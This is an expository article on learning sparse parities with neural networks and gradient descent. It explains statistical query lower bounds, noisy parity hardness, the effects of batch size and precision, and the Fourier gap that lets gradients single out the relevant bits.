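# Learning Sparse Parities with Gradient Descent: Hidden Progress, Resource Tradeoffs and Sudden Gains

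## The sparse parity problem

In the sparse parity problem, a task in learning theory, a learner receives random strings of bits, each with a label that depends on the same few positions, and must find those positions. The label is the parity of the bits in those positions, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. A few dozen examples usually contain enough information to identify the positions, but a learner that relies on noisy averages over the data can do little better than try every possible set. Cryptographers build on a noisy version of the problem because it is so hard. Deep learning researchers study the problem because ordinary neural networks solve small instances of it after a long stretch of training in which their error barely changes. This makes it one of the simplest known settings in which an ability appears suddenly.

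*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel et al., 2023) describes a light bulb with $n$ switches. Only $k$ of the switches affect the bulb, and flipping any one of those $k$ always changes its state. An observer sees the positions of all the switches and the state of the bulb at random moments, and has to work out which $k$ switches affect it.

For the mathematics it helps to write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$ instead of 0 or 1. An input is then a string $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, with all $2^n$ strings equally likely. There is a hidden set $S$ of $k$ relevant positions, and the label is the product of the bits at those positions:

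$$y = \chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i .$$

The product is $-1$ when an odd number of the relevant bits equal $-1$, and $+1$ otherwise. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the bits, with $-1$ representing 1. The $(n,k)$-parity problem is to find $S$ from labelled examples $(x, y)$, where $k$ is the parity order.

Take $n = 5$ and $k = 2$, with $S = \{2, 4\}$. The learner starts with ten possible pairs, and three examples happen to be enough:

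| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ | Label | Pairs that fit every example so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | + | + | − | − | {1,2}, {1,5}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {3,5}, {4,5} |
| − | − | + | − | + | + | {1,2}, {2,4}, {3,5} |
| + | − | − | − | + | + | {2,4} |

In the first row the label is $-1$, so exactly one bit of the hidden pair is $-1$. Only positions 2 and 5 hold negative bits, so the pair contains exactly one of them, which leaves six candidates. The next two rows cut these to three and then to one. Finding the pair in three rows took a little luck, because three labels can form only eight patterns and there are ten possible pairs.

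### A near miss scores no better than a wild guess

Suppose the learner guesses $\{2, 3\}$, which is half right. To see how often the guess matches the label, multiply the two. Since $x_2^2 = 1$, the shared bit drops out:

$$(x_2 x_3)(x_2 x_4) = x_3 x_4 .$$

The right-hand side is $+1$ on exactly half of all strings, so the guess has an accuracy of exactly 50%, the same as a coin toss. The same cancellation works for any two sets $S$ and $S'$. Bits in both sets square to 1, and each bit in only one of them is an independent coin flip with mean zero, so

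$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_{S'}(x)\,\chi_S(x)] = 0 \quad\text{whenever } S' \ne S .$$

If the two sets are the same, the average is 1. Different parities are orthogonal, so a guess with $k-1$ of the $k$ positions correct gets the same score as a guess with none correct. As Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, correlations cannot distinguish one wrong answer from another.

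Knowing only some of the relevant bits does not help predict the label. Given the values of $k-1$ of them, the last is still uniformly random, and so is the label. If the label were instead the majority vote of the relevant bits (for odd $k$), each would agree with the label more than half the time, and a learner could find them by testing the $n$ positions one by one. With parity and $k \geq 2$, every position has zero correlation with the label, and a search that swaps positions in and out to improve its accuracy finds no improvement until it reaches $S$ itself.

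### Few examples, many candidates

Orthogonality makes the search hard, but it also means that few examples are needed. A wrong set matches the label of a random example with probability exactly one half, so each new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. In *On learning k-parities with and without noise*, Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal (2015) use this halving to conclude that about $k \log n$ examples suffice, which is on the order of the logarithm of the number of candidate sets.

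For $n = 50$ and $k = 3$ there are $\binom{50}{3} = 19{,}600$ candidate sets. Identifying the right one takes $\log_2 19{,}600 \approx 14$ bits of information, and each label supplies at most one bit. On average, about 1.2 wrong sets still fit all the labels after 14 examples, and about 0.02 after 20.

The obvious way to use those 20 examples is to check all 19,600 sets against them. A computer does this instantly, but the number of sets grows roughly like $n^k/k!$. At $n = 100$ and $k = 10$, the information required only triples, to 44 bits, while the number of sets rises to about 17 trillion. This is the gap between the problem's statistical difficulty (how many examples it requires) and its computational difficulty (how many steps it takes).

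Splitting $S$ into two halves, $A$ and $B$, narrows the gap. Because $y = \chi_A(x)\chi_B(x)$, the value $\chi_A(x)$ equals $y\,\chi_B(x)$ on every example. The learner can therefore compute the column of values that each half-size set produces on the data, multiply each column by the labels, and look for a match between the original and multiplied columns. For $n = 50$ and $k = 4$, this means handling 1,225 pairs instead of 230,300 sets of four. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give roughly $\binom{n}{k/2}$ steps as the best running time known to them with only about $k \log n$ examples. The exponent is half as large, but it still grows with $k$.

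### Gaussian elimination and the effect of noise

With more examples the exponent disappears altogether. Go back to zeros and ones: let $a_i = 1$ where $x_i = -1$, and let the unknown $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ belongs to $S$ and 0 if not. Every example then becomes a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. The three examples in the table become

$$s_2 + s_5 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_4 = 0, \qquad s_2 + s_3 + s_4 = 0 .$$

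Given $n$ independent equations, Gaussian elimination (the schoolbook method of adding equations together to remove unknowns) finds $S$ in about $n^3$ steps, whatever the value of $k$. It needs about $n$ examples because it doesn't use the fact that few of the $s_i$ equal 1. With that fact, $k \log n$ examples would contain enough information to determine $S$. For example, the three equations above have four solutions, but only one contains exactly two ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues listed as an open question whether any fast algorithm can find $S$ from a number of examples polynomial in $k \log n$.

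The noiseless problem is easy for an algorithm that can work on individual examples exactly. Noise that flips each label with probability $p$ makes elimination unreliable, because elimination adds equations together and their errors accumulate. A sum of $t$ equations has a correlation of only $(1-2p)^t$ with the correct value. At $p = 0.1$, a sum of 25 equations has a correlation of about 0.004, so it is right 50.2% of the time. Noise affects exhaustive search much less. The true set still matches about 90% of the labels and every wrong set about 50%, so the same approach works with several times more examples.

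No fast method is known for the noisy problem, and most researchers expect that none exists. The conjecture is that learning a sparse parity from noisy labels takes $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps, with an exponent that grows at least in proportion to $k$, even when the noise rate shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. Barak and colleagues trace this conjecture to a 2003 paper by Michael Alekhnovich, and several cryptographic schemes depend on it.

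The limited progress so far has come from the halving trick. With noise, the two matching columns are correlated rather than equal, so the task is to find a single correlated pair among about $N = n^{k/2}$ random columns. Theorists call this the light bulb problem, because it can be pictured as finding two bulbs whose random blinking is partly synchronized. According to *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem* (2023), the fastest known algorithms for noisy sparse parity come from this problem. Comparing all pairs takes about $N^2$ steps. Gregory Valiant used fast matrix multiplication to reduce this to about $N^{1.62}$, and Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen (2015), in *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations*, reached about $N^{1.58}$. For the original problem, these correspond to roughly $n^{0.81k}$ and $n^{0.79k}$ steps. Chen, Shu and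 Zhou (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, added a simpler method for data with few wrong labels.

These improvements lower the constant in front of $k$ but do not refute the conjecture. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports no known algorithm that runs in $n^{o(k)}$ steps, where the exponent would grow more slowly than $k$. Recent progress on two closely related problems has also been limited. In the dense version, where the hidden set may have any size, the best algorithms are over 20 years old, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026); the faster of them takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps. In noisy $k$-XOR, each equation involves only $k$ unknowns, but the secret is not sparse. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms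 For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, calls progress on this problem "surprisingly limited". His own improvement, for noise rate $n^{-\delta}$ with $\delta$ between 0 and 1, cuts the required number of examples by a factor of about $n^{1-\delta}$.

Nobody has found a fast algorithm in decades, which suggests that none exists but doesn't prove it. Researchers have proved that some restricted kinds of learner can't solve the problem quickly. These include statistical query learners, a class that covers gradient descent when its gradients are imprecise.

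### Networks, losses and Fourier coefficients

Most of the experiments on sparse parity use a two-layer network. It computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} u_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j) + \beta .$$

Each of the $r$ terms is a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the input bits, adds an offset $b_j$, and applies a fixed function $\sigma$ to the result, usually the ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$. The network's width is the number of neurons $r$, and its prediction is the sign of $f(x)$. Training starts from random weights.

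Such a network has no trouble representing a parity. For $S = \{2, 4\}$, two neurons suffice:

$$\sigma(x_2 + x_4) + \sigma(-x_2 - x_4) - 1 = |x_2 + x_4| - 1 = x_2 x_4 .$$

According to Barak and colleagues, the minimum width a ReLU network needs to represent a parity of order $k$ is $k$. The difficulty is getting from random weights to weights that represent the parity.

Training needs a loss, a number that is lower when the output fits the label better. The hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, falls to zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The correlation loss, $-y f(x)$, has no such floor. Theorists like it because its gradient is simple. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of $B$ examples at each step, averages the gradient of the loss over the batch, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

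$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \left( \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i; \theta_t)\big) \right).$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Many experiments add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

In online training every batch is fresh, so $T$ steps use $m = TB$ distinct examples. In offline training SGD reuses a fixed dataset of $m$ examples for any number of steps. The distinction matters more for parity than for many other tasks, because parity needs few examples but many steps. Online training draws new examples at every step, even though a much smaller dataset would contain the same information about the parity.

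The last tool is the Fourier coefficient. Any function $f$ on strings of $\pm 1$ can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities, and orthogonality gives the weights. The weight on $\chi_S$ is the correlation of $f$ with that parity,

$$\hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\, \chi_S(x)\right].$$

The majority vote of three bits, for instance, equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 x_2 x_3 ,$$

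so it has a coefficient of $\tfrac12$ on each single bit, $-\tfrac12$ on the product of all three, and zero on every pair. For a function with values $\pm 1$, a coefficient of $c$ means agreement on a fraction $(1+c)/2$ of strings, and majority does agree with each of its bits 75% of the time.

Because parities are orthogonal, a parity has one Fourier coefficient equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Majority correlates with several parities at once, and so do the functions that neurons compute. Gradient descent can use these correlations. Under the correlation loss, the gradient for any weight is the average of $-y$ times the derivative of $f$ with respect to that weight. Since $y$ is the parity $\chi_S$, that average over all strings is the negative of the derivative's Fourier coefficient at $S$. This coefficient may be very small, but it need not be zero.

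### From XOR to a test case for deep learning

Parity has been a difficult example for neural networks almost from the start. Edelman and colleagues trace its use to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which studied the single-layer networks of the time. One threshold unit, which outputs the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, cannot compute even the XOR of two bits. The sum must be positive for $(+,+)$ and $(-,-)$, and adding those two conditions gives $b > 0$. But it must be negative for the other two strings, which gives $b < 0$.

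A second layer removes that obstacle, but the network still has to be trained. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah used parities to show how gradient-based learning can fail. In 2020 Amit Daniely and Eran Malach proved that networks can learn sparse parities, but only for input distributions that reveal information about the relevant bits. In 2022 Barak and colleagues used SGD to train a range of fairly standard networks on uniformly random inputs. On small instances, the networks found $S$ after a long plateau in the loss, and the number of steps they took was not far above the statistical query lower bound.

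## What the statistical query bound says about gradient descent

Gaussian elimination finds the hidden set quickly because it works on individual examples. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, defined a kind of learner that cannot do this. A statistical query (SQ) learner never receives an example. It puts questions to an oracle, an idealized source of answers, which returns approximate averages over all possible examples. Each query is a function $\phi(x, y)$ that assigns every labelled example a number between $-1$ and $1$, together with a tolerance $\tau$. The oracle may return any value $v$ that satisfies

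$$\left| v - \mathbb{E}[\phi(x,y)] \right| \le \tau .$$

Kearns used queries with values 0 and 1 and called $\tau$ the allowed approximation error. *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) uses the word "tolerance" and queries with values $\pm 1$.

To test whether the hidden set is $\{2,3\}$, for example, a learner can send the query $\phi(x,y) = y\,x_2x_3$. By orthogonality, the true average is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so any tolerance below one half is enough to tell them apart. A learner that tests every candidate this way finds $S$ after at most $\binom{n}{k}$ queries.

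Kearns wanted a general method for learning from noisy labels. Random label flips corrupt individual examples, but they change averages in a predictable way that a learner can correct for. He proved that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can also be learned efficiently when labels flip at random, at any rate below one half. Almost every class then known to be learnable could also be learned from statistical queries, with the notable exception of parity.

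Some problems can be learned efficiently from noisy labels but not with statistical queries. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000) gives an algorithm that learns parities on the first $O(\log n \log\log n)$ bits from noisy labels in polynomial time, which no SQ learner can do. The SQ bound therefore differs from the conjecture that noisy sparse parity is hard, because the bound is proven and applies to a weaker class of learners.

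### Each query rules out few parities

The proof takes only a few lines. Split the query into a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies it:

$$\phi(x,y) = a(x) + y\,b(x), \qquad a(x) = \frac{\phi(x,1)+\phi(x,-1)}{2}, \qquad b(x) = \frac{\phi(x,1)-\phi(x,-1)}{2}.$$

When the hidden set is $S$, the label is $\chi_S(x)$, and the true average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[a(x)] + \hat b(S) .$$

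Only the second term, the Fourier coefficient of $b$ at $S$, depends on the hidden set $S$.

Few of these coefficients can be large. Parseval's identity equates the sum of a function's squared Fourier coefficients with the average of its square. Since $b$ never leaves the range from $-1$ to $1$,

$$\sum_{S} \hat b(S)^2 = \mathbb{E}[b(x)^2] \le 1 ,$$

and so at most $1/\tau^2$ sets can have a coefficient larger than $\tau$ in size. The majority vote of three bits, with its four coefficients of size one half, comes as close to this limit as possible.

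Now suppose the oracle returns $\mathbb{E}[a(x)]$ whenever the rules allow it. That answer is valid for every $S$ with $|\hat b(S)| \le \tau$, so it eliminates at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates. After $q$ queries the learner has eliminated at most $q/\tau^2$, and if two sets remain it has no way to choose between them. To identify $S$ for certain it needs

$$\frac{q}{\tau^2} \ge \binom{n}{k} - 1 ,$$

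which for fixed $k$ is of order $n^k$.

Asking only for a predictor that beats chance barely helps. A predictor with values $\pm 1$ also correlates above $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ parities, so it counts as one more query. If nature picks $S$ at random, the learner ends up with accuracy above $(1+\tau)/2$ with probability at most

$$\frac{q+1}{\tau^2 \binom{n}{k}} ,$$

even if the learner makes random choices of its own.

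For $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, there are 19,600 candidate sets, and a learner with tolerance $0.1$ needs at least 196 queries. For $n = 100$ and $k = 10$, it needs at least about 173 billion. Exhaustive search works at the same tolerance with one query per candidate, so no other method can use fewer queries by more than a factor of about 100. The bound is weaker at smaller tolerances. At $0.01$, it requires only two queries for $n = 50$ and $k = 3$.

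Kearns proved the original result slightly differently, for parities of every size at once. He drew the hidden set at random and showed that the true answer to a fixed query has variance at most $1/2^{n+2}$. The same calculation for parities of order $k$ gives a bound of $1/\binom{n}{k}$. At $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 0.007, so the answer to any fixed query hardly depends on which three bits are in the hidden set.

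Neither argument limits the computing done between queries. The bound holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power, because the answers it receives do not contain the information it needs. The result therefore rests on no unproven assumption, unlike most hardness results in cryptography.

Blum and colleagues extended the bound beyond parities. They defined the statistical query dimension of a class as the largest $d$ for which the class contains $d$ functions with pairwise correlations of at most $1/d^3$. If every query has tolerance at least $d^{-1/3}$, learning even slightly better than chance takes at least $d^{1/3}/2$ queries. Conversely, $d$ queries of tolerance $1/(3d^3)$ are always enough for a small advantage over chance. Parities are the extreme case, since their correlations are exactly zero. A decision tree with about $n$ leaves can compute a parity on $\log n$ bits,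 so statistical query learners cannot learn polynomial-size decision trees in polynomial time either.

### Correlational queries

A correlational query has the form $y\,g(x)$, so its average is the correlation between the label and a function of the input. A general query may depend on the label in any way. The distinction makes no difference for parity, because the split into $a(x) + y\,b(x)$ turns every general query into a correlational one plus a constant, and a learner that knows the inputs are uniformly random can calculate that constant without the oracle.

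The difference appears when labels take more than two values. Suppose the label is

$$y = x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 ,$$

with the positions hidden among $n$. This function correlates with only two parities, of orders 3 and 4, so a learner restricted to correlational queries of constant tolerance needs on the order of $n^3$ of them. But squaring the label gives

$$y^2 = 2 + 2x_4 .$$

The average of $y^2 x_i$ is 2 for position 4 and 0 for every other position, so $n$ general queries (scaled down to the permitted range) reveal the fourth bit.

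Gradient descent with the squared loss cannot use this shortcut directly. The gradient of $\tfrac12 (f - y)^2$ is $f\,\nabla f - y\,\nabla f$, so the label enters only through its correlation with $\nabla f$. Lower bounds for correlational queries therefore apply to noisy gradients of the squared loss, even on problems that are easy to solve with general queries. With $\pm 1$ labels the choice of loss does not matter, because every loss gradient has the form $a(x) + y\,b(x)$.

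### A gradient step as a bundle of queries

At each training step, the derivative of the loss with respect to one weight is a function of $x$ and $y$. Its average over all examples is a statistical query if the derivative is bounded, since it can then be scaled to $[-1,1]$. A full gradient for a network with $p$ weights and offsets therefore takes $p$ queries. A two-layer network of width $r$ has $p = r(n+2) + 1$, which is 5,201 for $n = 50$ and $r = 100$.

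Training for $T$ steps amounts to $Tp$ queries. Each step's queries depend on earlier answers through the weights, which the proof allows. The proof also uses no property of the network, so the bound holds for any architecture and any loss. If every gradient entry may be wrong by up to $\tau$, reliably finding $S$ requires $Tp/\tau^2$ to be at least about $\binom{n}{k}$.

In practice the error comes mostly from sampling. An average over $B$ random examples typically misses the true mean by about $1/\sqrt{B}$. Setting $\tau^2 = 1/B$ and writing $m = TB$ for the number of examples in online training gives

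$$m\,p \gtrsim \binom{n}{k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \gtrsim \frac{n^{k-1}}{k!\,r} ,$$

since each neuron has about $n$ weights. This is why a cost of order $n^k$ in queries corresponds to order $n^{k-1}$ in examples when the width does not grow with $n$. Kearns counted about $q/\tau^2$ examples for a learner that draws new ones for every query, which would mean $n^k$ here. Backpropagation uses the same batch for all $n$ weights of a neuron and so saves a factor of $n$, apart from a logarithmic factor needed to keep all the errors small at once.

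This count is a very weak lower bound at the sizes common in experiments. For $n = 50$, $k = 3$ and $r = 100$, it is only four examples, fewer than the 14 or so needed to identify the set even with unlimited computing. For $n = 100$ and $k = 10$ at the same width, it is 1.7 billion. Comparisons between trained networks and the SQ bound therefore focus on exponents, which describe how fast the requirements grow with $n$ and $k$. Width also affects the count, because a wider network makes more queries per step. Edelman and colleagues built on this to relate data, training steps, width and the chance of success in a single bound.

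Replacing $\tau$ with $1/\sqrt B$ is a rule of thumb, not part of the theorem. The proof relies on an oracle that chooses its errors adversarially, hiding the signal whenever the tolerance permits, whereas sampling errors are random and average out. An oracle with tolerance 0.1 can hide a signal of size 0.007 however often the learner repeats the query. A batch of 100 examples also has an error of about 0.1, but averaging 10,000 such batches reduces the error to about 0.001, which is small enough to detect the signal. SGD with a small learning rate has a similar averaging effect, because the weights change little while adding up the gradients of many successive batches.

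Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, replaced the hostile oracle with ordinary random noise. In their setting, each training step uses a fresh batch and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, and the hidden function is random. For a random parity of order $k$, their bound on the trained network's accuracy on new examples becomes

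$$\Pr[\text{correct}] \le \frac12 + \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac1B + \frac{1}{\binom nk}\right)^{1/4} .$$

Here $J$, called the junk flow, measures how far the gradients would move the weights if the labels were chosen by coin flip. It depends on the network and the training settings but not on $S$. The term $1/\binom{n}{k}$ is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen parities, which equals the chance of choosing the same parity twice.

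With very large batches, only the second term remains. If $k$ grows with $n$, this term shrinks faster than any polynomial, so a polynomial-size network trained for polynomially many steps with modest noise cannot do noticeably better than guessing. With small batches, $1/B$ dominates, and the bound soon exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out.

The noise in the large-batch case can be extremely weak. For parities of arbitrary size, Abbe and Sandon proved that full gradient descent fails for up to $2^{n/10}$ steps even when the noise in the weights has variance of only $2^{-n/10}$. Such weak noise is enough because averaging makes the contributions of different examples to the full gradient nearly cancel, and the remainder is even smaller than the noise. If noise this small affected the labels instead, Gaussian elimination could round it away.

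### Batch size and numerical precision

Abbe and Sandon proved the opposite result for a batch size of 1, where SGD on a specially constructed network learns parities of any size in polynomially many steps. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, showed that which result applies depends on the batch size relative to the precision of the arithmetic.

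In the paper's model, each training step clips every example's gradient to the range from $-1$ to $1$, averages the clipped gradients over a batch of $B$ fresh examples, and rounds each entry of the average to a multiple of $\rho$. Eight bits of precision correspond roughly to $\rho = 1/256$.

**Coarse gradients.** If $B\rho^2$ exceeds a constant times $\log(Tp/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is a small allowance for extra error, then an SQ learner can reproduce the whole training run with $Tp$ queries of tolerance $\rho/8$. The batch is so large that its average gradient differs from the true mean by much less than the rounding error. The true mean would therefore be an equally acceptable input to the rounding, and differences between batches do not reliably survive it. The parity bound then applies in full, so reliable success requires $64\,Tp/\rho^2$ to be at least about $\binom nk$, for every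 architecture and every choice of initial weights.

If the batch size $B$ and gradient rounding error $\rho$ satisfy $B\rho < 1/8$, SGD can simulate any learning algorithm that works on individual examples. The average of a yes-or-no property over a batch is a multiple of $1/B$, so when the rounding error is well below $1/B$, the exact number of examples with that property can be recovered from the average.

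Abbe and colleagues use such counts to extract a complete example from a series of batches. The procedure treats a label and its input as one string of $n+1$ bits and builds up a prefix, starting from an empty one. On each new batch, it counts how many strings begin with the prefix and, among those, how many have a 1 at each later position. If several strings match, it adds one bit to the prefix, choosing 0 or 1 in proportion to the counts. If no string matches, it tries another batch with the same prefix. Once exactly one string matches, the counts at the later positions are the remaining bits of that string. With batches of 32 random strings, a prefix of about five bits leaves one match on average. In general, the procedure is guaranteed to extract each example in an expected number of batches proportional to $n$.

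A gradient step can carry out this counting. Their simplest construction uses labels 0 and 1 and the model

$$f_w(x) = 1 - w \cdot \Phi(x) ,$$

where the entries of $\Phi(x)$ are the properties to count. At $w = 0$ the model predicts 1 for every input, so only examples labelled 0 have any loss. One gradient step on the squared loss, with a learning rate of 1, sets $w$ to the average of $\Phi(x)$ over the batch with the examples labelled 1 counted as zero. The answer to the query is now stored in the weights. A second model that predicts 0 at the start handles the examples labelled 1. The full network chains many such pieces together, and other parts of it, fixed by the initial weights, read the stored answers and compute the next query.

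In this way a network can run Gaussian elimination. Elimination needs about $n$ examples, and extracting each one takes about $n$ batches, so roughly $n^2$ training steps are enough for any parity order. The network has polynomial size, and its initial weights contain the elimination program but no information about $S$.

The power of SGD is unknown between the two regimes, for batch sizes from about $1/\rho$ to about $\log(n)/\rho^2$. With $\rho = 1/256$, the simulation works for batches smaller than 32, and the SQ bound applies only somewhere above 65,536. With $\rho = 2^{-24}$, roughly the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the first threshold is about two million examples and the second is above $10^{14}$. Typical training runs use batches of tens to thousands of examples, well inside the regime where no SQ bound holds for all networks.

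Abbe and colleagues show that full-batch gradient descent on a fixed dataset of $m$ examples can also imitate any sample-based algorithm if $\rho < 1/(8m)$. The SQ bound is harder to establish in this offline setting because every step reuses the same examples, so errors can accumulate in ways that depend on the data. The proof that SQ learners can match the training run needs $m$ to be at least of order $Tp/\rho^2$, up to logarithmic factors. For fresh batches, the dependence on $T$ and $p$ was only logarithmic.

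The construction by Abbe and colleagues rules out a proof that small-batch SGD obeys the SQ bound on every network. A proof for standard networks would have to use their architecture or their random initial weights. The construction does not show that ordinary networks perform Gaussian elimination. Its initial weights implement the whole algorithm, and SGD only supplies the data. Abbe and colleagues write that it "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice".

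The bound of order $n^k$ is thus a theorem only for gradients that are noisy or coarse enough. For ordinary small-batch SGD, it is a benchmark for how much computation a learner would need if it gained nothing from individual examples beyond their contribution to an average. Barak and colleagues use it as a benchmark when they describe their networks as learning near the computational limit.

### Why one fixed parity is hard

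The SQ bound covers all parities of a given order together. It implies that for every learner, some hidden set is hard, but that set may differ between learners. No single parity is hard for all learners. For example, a program that always prints $\{2,4\}$ solves the parity on positions 2 and 4 without looking at any data. The bound therefore cannot explain why a network fails on one particular parity.

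For standard networks, symmetry closes most of this gap. The random initial weights have the same distribution for every input position, and training treats all positions alike, so the probability of success is the same for every set of size $k$. If the average over these sets is low, so is the probability for each one. Abbe and Sandon use this argument to extend their result from a random parity to a fixed one.

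The argument weakens when few sets have the same size as $S$. Only one set has size $n$, so for the parity of all the bits the average covers a single case and symmetry gives no bound. Gradient training still fails on this full parity, even when $n$ is only moderately large. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved a bound that covers this case for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent with random noise. They analyzed the gradient directly, using the Fourier coefficients of the function that indicates which inputs activate a neuron.

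## How the gradient singles out the relevant bits

The same Fourier coefficients explain why gradient descent fails on long parities and succeeds on short ones. Barak and colleagues start from a single ReLU neuron, $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, with every weight equal to 1 and the correlation loss $-y f(x)$. This neuron cannot represent a parity, but its gradient is enough to identify $S$.

The derivative of the ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. The average gradient for the weight on bit $i$ is therefore

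$$g_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\, y\, x_i\, \mathbf{1}\{x_1 + \dots + x_n > 0\} \right].$$

The product $y\,x_i$ is a parity. If $i$ is a relevant bit, $x_i$ cancels with its copy in the label, leaving the parity of the other $k-1$ relevant bits. If $i$ is irrelevant, the product is a parity of $k+1$ bits.

With $n$ odd, there are no ties, and the indicator equals $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Maj}(x)$, where $\mathrm{Maj}$ is the majority vote of all $n$ bits. The constant $\tfrac12$ has zero correlation with any parity of one or more bits. For $k \ge 2$ this gives

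$$g_i = \begin{cases} -\tfrac12\, \widehat{\mathrm{Maj}}(S \setminus \{i\}) & \text{if } i \in S, \\[2pt] -\tfrac12\, \widehat{\mathrm{Maj}}(S \cup \{i\}) & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

Majority is symmetric in its input bits, so its coefficient on a set depends only on the set's size. If $M_j$ is the coefficient on sets of $j$ bits, the gradient is $-\tfrac12 M_{k-1}$ on every relevant bit and $-\tfrac12 M_{k+1}$ on every irrelevant bit.

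### Five bits, two of them relevant

For $n = 5$ and $k = 2$, the two coefficients can be worked out by hand. The majority vote depends on $x_1$ only when the other four bits are tied, which happens for 6 of their 16 patterns. In a tie, the vote equals $x_1$. The correlation between $x_1$ and the vote is therefore $M_1 = 6/16 = 0.375$.

For three bits, $M_3$ is the average of the vote times $x_1x_2x_3$. Again, only ties among the four bits other than $x_1$ contribute. In a tie the vote equals $x_1$, so the product reduces to $x_2x_3$. When two of the four bits are positive and two are negative, a given pair agrees one time in three, so $x_2x_3$ averages $-\tfrac13$. Ties occur with probability $0.375$, so $M_3 = -\tfrac13 \times 0.375 = -0.125$.

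The gradient is $-0.1875$ on each of the two relevant bits and $+0.0625$ on each of the three irrelevant ones, so it is three times as large in magnitude on the relevant bits and has the opposite sign. One exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises the relevant weights from 1 to 1.1875 and lowers the irrelevant weights from 1 to 0.9375. The two largest weights are now those on the bits in $S$, even though no single bit is correlated with the label.

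The same argument about ties gives a formula for every odd $n$ and odd $j$:

$$M_j = (-1)^{\frac{j-1}{2}}\; \frac{\binom{(n-1)/2}{(j-1)/2}}{\binom{n-1}{j-1}} \cdot \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{|M_{k-1}|}{|M_{k+1}|} = \frac{n-k}{k-1} .$$

For fixed $k$, the ratio of the relevant gradients to the irrelevant ones grows with $n$. But both shrink, so sampling noise can hide the difference between them.

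### The Fourier gap

Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. A function $h$ has a $\gamma$-Fourier gap at $S$ if

$$|\hat h(S^-)| \ge |\hat h(S^+)| + \gamma$$

for every set $S^-$ made by removing one element from $S$ and every set $S^+$ made by adding one. The function that matters for learning is the derivative of the neuron's output, $h(x) = \sigma'(w \cdot x)$. In the five-bit case, majority has a gap of 0.25 and the neuron's derivative has a gap of half that, 0.125.

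If a learner estimates every entry of the gradient with an error below $\gamma/2$, the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values correspond exactly to the relevant bits. The error shrinks each relevant entry by less than $\gamma/2$ and enlarges each irrelevant one by less than $\gamma/2$, so every relevant entry stays larger than every irrelevant one.

For majority, the gap is at least $0.03\,(n-1)^{-(k-1)/2}$ when $n \ge 4k$. The exponent follows from Parseval's identity, which says that the squares of all the coefficients sum to 1. The $\binom{n}{k-1}$ coefficients of order $k-1$ are equal, and for fixed $k$ their share of this sum does not vanish as $n$ grows. At $n = 51$, for example, single bits account for about 64% of the sum and triples for 11%. Each coefficient of order $k-1$ therefore has size about $\binom{n}{k-1}^{-1/2}$, up to a constant factor, and this size is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$.

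Bringing the sampling error of about $1/\sqrt B$ down to the size of the gap takes

$$B \approx \frac{1}{\gamma^2} \approx n^{k-1}$$

examples, times a factor of order $\log n$ to keep all $n$ entries accurate at once. The exact values for $n = 51$ are:

| Parity order $k$ | Gradient on a relevant bit | Gradient on an irrelevant bit | Ratio | Examples for the noise to match the gap | Bits of information needed to identify $S$ |
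|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 49 | 165 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.000073 | 16 | 430,000 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.000073 | 0.0000081 | 9 | 118 million | 24 |

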